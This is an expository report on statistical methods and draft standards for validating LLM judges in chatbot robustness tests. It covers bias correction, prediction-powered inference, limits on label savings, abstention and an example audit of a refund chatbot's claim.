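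Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxicity classifiers and on a chatbot's safety, with Llama models as judges, and it kept the risk of a wrong pass at about 5%. They describe this as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. They say the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or labels are very few, and they mention a possible remedy, Clopper-Pearson bounds, which are exact for small counts. They also warn against choosing the judge on the same labels that are then used to measure its error rates. The judge that looks best on a sample does so partly by luck, so its measured error rates will be too low.

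### When the human labels are better alone

If people have labelled a random sample of the test pairs, the tester could skip the judge and report the share of failures in that sample. With 400 random labels and a failure rate of 4%, the 95% interval is about 2.1% to 5.9%. This is slightly narrower than the interval from the corrected judge, which used 2,200 labels and another 2,000 judged pairs.

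Feng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both work out when the corrected judge does better. If the number of judged pairs is unlimited and people label a large random sample, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance when

F(1 − F) × (TPR + TNR − 1)² > (1 − F) × TNR(1 − TNR) + F × TPR(1 − TPR).

In the example, the left side is 0.022 and the right side is 0.052, so using the labels alone is better. The corrected estimate has about 2.4 times the variance of the estimate from the labels alone. With the same true positive rate, the correction would be worth using only if the judge raised false alarms on fewer than about 1.8% of sound pairs, rather than 5%.

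The correction requires a very accurate judge when failures are rare. If a judge is right 99% of the time on both failures and sound pairs, the correction improves on the labels alone only when the failure rate is above about 1%. At 95% accuracy the failure rate must be above 6.3%, and at 90% it must be above 17%. Below about 85% accuracy, the correction never improves on the labels alone.

Lee and colleagues placed seven recent judges on this scale using comparisons from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

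### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula is wasteful with a random sample of labels. It uses them to learn about the judge, then discards what they show directly, which is how many of the sampled pairs failed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that keeps this information. The tester takes the judge's average over all the judged pairs and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled ones. With hᵢ for the human label and jᵢ for the judge's verdict, as before, and m labelled pairs, the estimate is

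F_PPI = (sum of jᵢ over n judged pairs) / n + (sum of hᵢ − jᵢ over m labelled pairs) / m,

and the 95% interval is

F_PPI ± 1.96 × √(s²(h − j)/m + s²(j)/n),

where s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. If the judge is accurate, h − j is nearly always zero, so its variance is small and a few labels are enough.

The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled pairs are independent draws from the same source and that nobody developed the judge on them. A tester who has rewritten the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the labels therefore needs new labelled pairs.

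Suppose the tester in the example draws 500 more test pairs from the same source, and both people and the judge assess them. People find 20 real failures, of which the judge misses 4, and it raises 24 false alarms. The average difference is (4 − 24) / 500, or −4%, so the estimate is 8% − 4% = 4%. All four methods below give that same estimate from the same data, but with different intervals:

| Method | 95% interval |
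|---|---|
| Correction formula | 0.9% to 7.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6% to 6.4% |
| The 500 human labels alone | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.5% to 5.5% |

The plain method is still worse than using the human labels alone, because this judge makes more errors than there are failures. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, which the tester sets from the data. The tuned estimate is λ times the prediction-powered estimate plus (1 − λ) times the human-only one. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. Here the best value is about 0.31, and the judge's 2,500 verdicts then narrow the interval about as much as 150 more human labels would.

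Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two families of methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and derive conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have strictly smaller variance than estimates from the correction formula.

The correction formula is still useful when the labelled pairs are not a random sample. Half of the 400 labelled pairs in the earlier example are failures, compared with 4% of the test pairs. The judge misses 40 of the 200 labelled failures and raises 10 false alarms on the 200 sound pairs, so the average difference is +7.5 percentage points. Plain prediction-powered inference would add this to the judge's 8% failure rate on the test pairs and give 15.5%. The correction formula gives the correct 4%, because it needs only the judge's two error rates to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since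 testers often collect labelled sets in advance and reuse them.

### Why a judge often cannot save more than half of the labels

Tuning ensures that a judge does no harm, at least in large samples, but how much can it help? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then even with unlimited judged items, each human label can be worth at most

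1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gets its own task right. The factor is then at most 2, so no way of correcting the judge can save more than half of the labels.

The proof has several conditions:

- Human labels and judge verdicts are both pass or fail. (A similar limit holds for tuned prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability.)
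- The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- The tester samples items at random and makes no use of their content to predict where the judge errs.

In a robustness test, the model's score is the share of pairs that pass. The chatbot in the example passes 96% of pairs and the judge agrees with people on 94.4%, so the limit applies, although nobody would call the judge less capable than the chatbot. The judge's agreement rate is lower than the chatbot's pass rate exactly when the judge makes more errors than there are real failures, which happens exactly when more than half of its flags are false alarms. A judge with a precision of 50% or less therefore can't save more than half of the labels.

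This judge has a precision of 40%, meaning that 40% of the pairs it flags are real failures. The squared correlation (ρ²) between its verdicts and the human labels is 0.29, so combining the two makes each human label at most as informative as 1.4 labels used alone. For its precision to exceed 50% at the same true positive rate, the judge would have to flag fewer than 3.3% of sound pairs. If only 1% of pairs were failures, it would have to flag fewer than 0.8%.

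Dorner and colleagues often measured savings much smaller than the limit. They used strong models from 2024 as judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail scores, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when those models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Earlier studies they cite found gains that rarely exceeded 50%. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts raised the factor, but not above 2 for the strongest models tested.

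Better judges than these now exist, but so do better chatbots, and the theorem depends on how the two compare. The limit does not apply if the judge's task is much easier than the chatbot's. If the judge makes a tenth as many errors as the chatbot, each label could be worth up to 20. A judge given the refund policy might achieve that ratio when the chatbot often misreads the policy, but probably not when the chatbot fails on only 1% of pairs.

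A judge's rate of agreement with people does not by itself show how many human labels its verdicts can save. A judge that flagged 4% of pairs at random would give the right failure rate for this chatbot and agree with people on 92% of pairs, but its verdicts would save no labels.

### When error rates differ between original and perturbed outputs

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates on the labelled set should also hold in the test if the tester uses the same judge and prompt for both. But the outputs in the test may differ from the labelled ones in ways that affect the judge. For example, the HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful outputs after a change of style.

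Suppose a tester has the judge rate each answer alone and measures the judge's error rates only on answers to the original questions. Adding typing errors to the questions leaves the share of unacceptable answers at 4%, but it makes the chatbot's answers shorter, and the judge wrongly rejects short answers more often.

| | Original answers | Perturbed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Really unacceptable | 4% | 4% |
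| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True negative rate | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Flagged by the judge | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Corrected with the original error rates | 4.0% | 10.4% |

The tester reports that typing errors raise the failure rate by 6.4 points, when the real effect is zero. Without any correction, the apparent effect would have been 4.8 points. The correction formula enlarged the error because it divides the difference by Youden's J, which is 0.75 here.

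The corrected rate can also be too low. If typing errors raised the share of unacceptable answers to 10%, but the judge caught only half of those, it would flag 9.5% of the perturbed answers. The tester's corrected rate would be 6%, which would miss most of the increase.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studies the same problem in comparisons between two models. The worse the judge, the more the formula magnifies any difference in its error rates. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

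A real judge's J can differ this much between the models it grades. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, its J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. For a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. In the biology case, a correction that used the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead, and its interval excluded the true value.

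Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, and using shared error rates only if that interval includes zero. He adds that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example above, with 200 labelled sound answers of each kind, the interval for the difference in true negative rates would run from about −0.1 to 10.1 points. It just includes zero, so the tester could easily pass the check and still report a false drop of 6.4 points.

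It is safer to label some perturbed outputs as well, and to label new ones for each new kind of perturbation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a version of its method that uses separate error rates for different groups of outputs, but each group then needs its own labels. Tuned prediction-powered inference also works if the labels are a random sample of the pairs under test. All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so none can correct for unreliable labels.

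### Letting the judge abstain

A tester can also keep only the verdicts that are likely to be right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, score the judge's confidence in each comparison and ignore verdicts that score below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that the remaining verdicts agree with the human majority at a rate the tester has set, with, for example, 90% confidence.

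To find the confidence cutoff, the tester starts with the strictest one and counts how often the judge disagrees with human labels on the items it would still decide. The tester uses this count to calculate an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate, then loosens the cutoff step by step, repeating the calculation and stopping before the limit exceeds the tolerated rate. If the tolerated rate is 10%, the first cutoff can pass only with at least 22 confident verdicts, even if the judge agrees with the human labels on all of them.

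The method works with any confidence score, but a poor one makes the judge abstain too often. Models overestimated how often people would agree with them, so Jung and colleagues had the judge imitate several annotators, giving it a few examples of each one's choices. They used the agreement among the imitations as the confidence score. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

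They also arranged judges in a cascade, in which a cheap model passes low-confidence comparisons to a more expensive one. On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 labelled comparisons, the cascade decided 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 without abstention never met the target. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% met it in 42% of runs.

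The guarantee covers overall agreement with people but not each kind of error, which is a serious gap for a robustness test. When failures are rare, a judge that passes every pair would meet a 90% agreement target while missing every failure. Jung and colleagues also compared the confidence scores only on items where people had named a winner, so the results don't show whether those scores are reliable when a judge calls two answers equal.

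Abstention can also distort the failure rate, as Dorner and colleagues point out. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 pairs are real failures and the judge abstains on 200 difficult pairs, including 30 of the failures. Even if all its other verdicts are right, it reports 10 failures in 800 pairs, or 1.25%, when the real rate is 4%. To correct this, the tester needs people to label a random sample of the 200 pairs, and then has to average the two groups' failure rates, weighted by group size. If 15% of the sample fails, the combined rate is 0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 15%, or 4%.

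Passing the difficult pairs to another model helps less than passing them to people. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades that began with a decision model, a cheap classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. When Jev, one of their two decision models, was confidently wrong, LLM judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The cascades saved money, but even with the best cutoffs, chosen in hindsight, they were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the strongest single judge.

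### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether researchers may use a judge in place of human raters. The test requires only a modest set of human-labelled examples. In trials with six models on ten datasets, some models passed on some tasks, and the result also depended on the prompt.

The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. The judge passes if agreement within these mixed sets of labels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human sets. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

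A pass is a reason to treat the judge as one more rater, but it does not give the judge's error rates, which a correction needs. If 4% of pairs are real failures, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain only about four, too few to measure the judge's true positive rate.

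## What draft standards and testing bodies ask of judges

Governments and standards bodies have begun to publish guidance that covers LLM judges, most of it voluntary or unfinished. It calls for testers to compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts but sets no minimum rate of agreement.

### Who has written guidance, and how binding it is

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* is a guide for outside testers on automated evaluations, in which a program or an LLM judge grades a model's answers. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia contributed to the guide and published it on 24 July 2026 through its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

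The guide is advice, with no penalty for ignoring it. A footnote mentions the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is closer to an obligation. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

The Network's guide mainly covers existing tests of what models can do. It leaves out how to build a new test, how to interpret results, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guide therefore only partly covers a robustness test of one company's chatbot, because a company that writes its own misspelt questions is building a test, and deciding whether a 3% failure rate is good enough is interpreting a result. The guide also excludes red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, even when the testing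 is automated, so it doesn't cover the adversarial safety tests in which some judges did little better than chance.

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary to adopt. The draft focuses on capabilities, but its introduction says many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. In July, the Network still linked to this first draft. The NIST centre that wrote it has since invited comments on a separate document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how much AI systems help people carry out tasks.

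ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification that fits chatbots better, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, for assessing generative systems that take text and return text. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment on its page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. Unlike the Network's guide, the specification would cover red teaming. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, and reports that a working group has prepared a draft. Once published, it would bind a company only if a law, a contract or a certifier required it.

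The specification is unlikely to include an accuracy requirement for judges. According to BSI, it will set out the main concerns about coverage and evaluation approach but will not directly provide quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. The proposal does not mention LLM judges.

The proposal relies on ISO/IEC 23282, which covers language-processing systems in general, for evaluation methods. The proposal's scope describes 23282 as an existing standard, but other passages label it "AWI" (approved work item), ISO's term for a project rather than a published standard. ISO's draft standard on robustness also refers to 23282 for metrics on language tasks. Two of the ISO documents most relevant to testing a chatbot therefore leave much of the scoring of free text to 23282.

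### What the Network tells testers to do

The Network wants testers to decide explicitly whether to automate the grading. It warns that automation can lead them to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they meant to measure. For example, a shop might start counting answers that mention the 30-day deadline because that is easier than finding out whether customers can act on the answers.

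According to the guide, testers who do use a judge should give it detailed grading instructions and validate its verdicts against human judgments "on a representative sample". The guide does not specify how large the sample should be, what it should represent, how many people should label it, or what agreement is good enough. It also tells testers to check the judge's bias and calibration but does not describe how.

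The guide suggests several optional measures "to improve reliability", including using more than one judge and prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference corrects only the overall failure rate, so it does not help a developer find which answers to fix.

One of the stricter rules is that testers should not adjust a prompt or any other part of the test on the items they use for the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. If the shop applied those shares to 500 labelled pairs, only 100 to 150 would be left to measure the judge's errors, and at a failure rate of 4% these would include four to six real failures. The Network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more, so the shop could reasonably tune the judge's prompt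 on 100 pairs and keep 400 for the final evaluation.

Testers should also keep judge logs, which record how the judge assessed each output, along with the model version, provider and scoring settings. These records let someone else audit the verdicts for errors. The guide also calls for confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty.

### A protocol with a few numbers

Norman and colleagues propose a more specific set of checks, based on their comparison of 21 judges. They call it the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol:

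1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside the agreement rate, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders and report its position bias score.
3. Run the judge at least three times at its least random setting, without letting the software reuse stored replies, and report test-retest reliability.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
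5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that the bias score is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is a research proposal, so nobody has to follow it, and its one pass mark is easy to meet. GPT-4o-mini passes the fifth step on MT-Bench, even though on JudgeBench it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the answers were swapped and had a kappa of only 0.325. The protocol would require testers to report that kappa but sets no minimum for it.

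The larger gap for a robustness test is that an organization could complete all five of the protocol's steps on public benchmarks without reading any of its own chatbot's answers. The protocol therefore needs the Network's human check on a representative sample. The Network's guide would also be better if it required kappa and swapped orders, as the protocol does.

### What testing firms did in Singapore

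Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025. For the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. The applications they tested included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a bank's email generator. Companies were most concerned about outputs that were inaccurate, incomplete or not robust enough.

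Nearly all the tests used an LLM judge, human reviewers or both. (The foundation's text gives 14 for judges and 13 for people, but its table reverses these totals.) The foundation recommends using judges "with skill and caution", by which it means writing careful prompts, comparing the judge's verdicts extensively with human ones, monitoring for "silent failures", explaining the judge's limits to whoever is accountable for the application, and budgeting enough money for computing.

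These recommendations come from a pilot, and the foundation gives no figures for how well they work. It did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows that testers used judges and compared them with people, but not how often the judges were right. Most firms ran only a few hundred test cases.

Some testers avoided using an LLM judge where they could. For the hospital, the testing firm Softserve used short programs to compare the extracted facts with a doctor's version and to check whether the recommendation followed from the official guideline. Standard Chartered's test of its email generator measured robustness by how similar the drafts generated from the same inputs were, but similarity does not show whether the drafts are acceptable.

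Testers can easily underestimate how many prompts they need. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, they need about 92,100 prompts, but a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in a guest article in the foundation's report that about 10,000 are enough. That many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

### RAND's comparison of grading prompts

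The official guidance gives little advice on how to write a judge's prompt, so testers have to look to research. In a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways to instruct a judge that rates one answer at a time. The simplest put the whole grading guide in one prompt. The other four used a model to rewrite the guide, split it into weighted sub-criteria, asked about each required item separately, or used software to tune the prompt on artificial examples.

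Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all released in 2024 or 2025, graded material that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and outputs from HarmBench. The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade as a share of the scale. These are two sets of results for GPT-4.1:

| Grading method | Average error, essays | Average error, HarmBench |
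|---|---|---|
| Whole guide in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Guide rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% |
| Guide split into sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Prompt tuned by software | 20.2% | 46.9% |

The simple method was best or close to best in most comparisons. In statistical tests on the HarmBench and DNA material, it lowered the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison was with weaker judges, Prometheus 1 and GPT-4.1 nano. On essays, GPT-4.1 came 3 points closer to the experts than non-experts did. On biology it came 1.5 points closer, which was not statistically significant. Dev and colleagues estimate that the judge costs less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts. However, each task had only three non-experts, and Dev and colleagues describe this part as a small pilot.

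A low average error would not be enough to qualify a judge for a robustness test. If 4% of the shop's answers were bad, a judge that passed every answer would have an average error of 4%, about the same as the best result in the study (3.8%, on the DNA records). The researchers advise test developers to validate a judge against experts in the field before using it.

### Auditing one robustness claim

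Suppose that the shop from the earlier examples publishes this claim:

> Our refund chatbot is robust to typing errors. Typing errors turned an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one in 3% of 2,000 test pairs, below our limit of 5%. An LLM judge gave the verdicts, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 300 pairs.

The reviewers labelled those 300 pairs some months earlier, for a test in which the shop reworded its questions instead of misspelling them. They found 12 real failures. An auditor who followed the existing guidance could check quite a lot:

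| Question for the shop | Where the requirement comes from | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| When did you set the 5% limit? | ISO's draft robustness standard | The shop could have picked a limit that fits the result |
| How did you choose the 300 pairs? | The Network | They may not resemble the 2,000 test pairs |
| Did you tune the judge's prompt on them? | The Network | If so, 96% is probably too high |
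| Can we see the judge's logs and settings? | The Network | Someone else can reread the verdicts |
| What is the margin of error? | The Network | 60 failures in 2,000 pairs gives 2.3% to 3.7% |
| What are the judge's kappa, position bias and test-retest reliability? | Norman and colleagues | A high agreement rate can hide a poor judge |
| How do you monitor the judge after launch? | AI Verify Foundation | It may begin to fail without anyone noticing |

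The shop could answer every question well and still have a chatbot that exceeds its limit. The margin of error in the table, for example, assumes that all the judge's verdicts are right.

The 96% agreement rate means that the judge and the reviewers disagreed on 12 of the 300 pairs. None of the guidance requires the shop to say how many of these were missed failures and how many were false alarms, but the correct failure rate depends on it:

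| | Mostly missed failures | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures missed, out of 12 | 9 | 2 |
| False alarms, out of 288 sound pairs | 3 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Failure rate after correction | 8.2% | 0% |

In the first case, the chatbot is well over the limit. In the second, the judge's false alarms alone could account for all 60 failures, and the formula gives a corrected rate slightly below zero. Reporting kappa, as Norman and colleagues recommend, would show that the first judge is worse, but not that the shop's 3% is too low. Both corrected rates are very uncertain because they rest on only 12 real failures.

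The labels also come from reworded questions, but the claim is about misspelt ones, on which the judge's error rates may differ. An auditor could argue that the 300 pairs are not a "representative sample", but the shop could reply that they came from the same chatbot and the same customers' questions. The guidance would be clearer if it required labels for each kind of perturbation that a claim mentions.

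The shop could fix both problems with 300 new labels. Its reviewers would read all 60 pairs the judge flagged and a random 240 of the 1,940 it passed. If they confirmed 40 of the flagged failures and found 3 failures among the 240, those 3 would represent about 24 missed failures in all the passed pairs. The estimated failure rate would then be 64 in 2,000, or 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 2.3% to 5.5%, so the shop still couldn't be sure of meeting its limit. If the reviewers found no failures among the 240, the upper end would be about 3.5% and the claim would hold, provided the reviewers were right.

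### When the judge changes

The existing guidance also has no rule for when the judge changes. Many organizations would use a judge hosted by another company, and Norman and colleagues warn that such models can change without notice. They ran all their tests within five weeks and describe their results as a snapshot. The Network tells testers to record the judge's version and to use the same graders when comparing models, but it does not say whether an earlier validation still counts after an update.

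Even similar models can perform very differently with the same method. With the software-tuned prompts in RAND's study, GPT-4.1 mini had an average error of 11.6% on HarmBench, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4.1. A team that upgraded from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 could have ended up with a much worse judge.

A small change in the judge's verdicts could overturn the shop's claim. The old judge flagged 60 of the 2,000 pairs. If a new version flagged 40 more of the same pairs, the reported failure rate would rise from 3% to 5% and no longer be below the limit, even though the chatbot's answers had not changed.

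A workable rule would be to keep the 2,000 human-labelled pairs and run every new version of the judge on them before using it. The shop would then measure the new version's false alarms and missed failures and publish the failure rate under both versions. Since a provider may update a model without saying so, the shop should also rerun the pairs regularly, perhaps monthly, and investigate if more verdicts change than ordinary variation between runs would explain.
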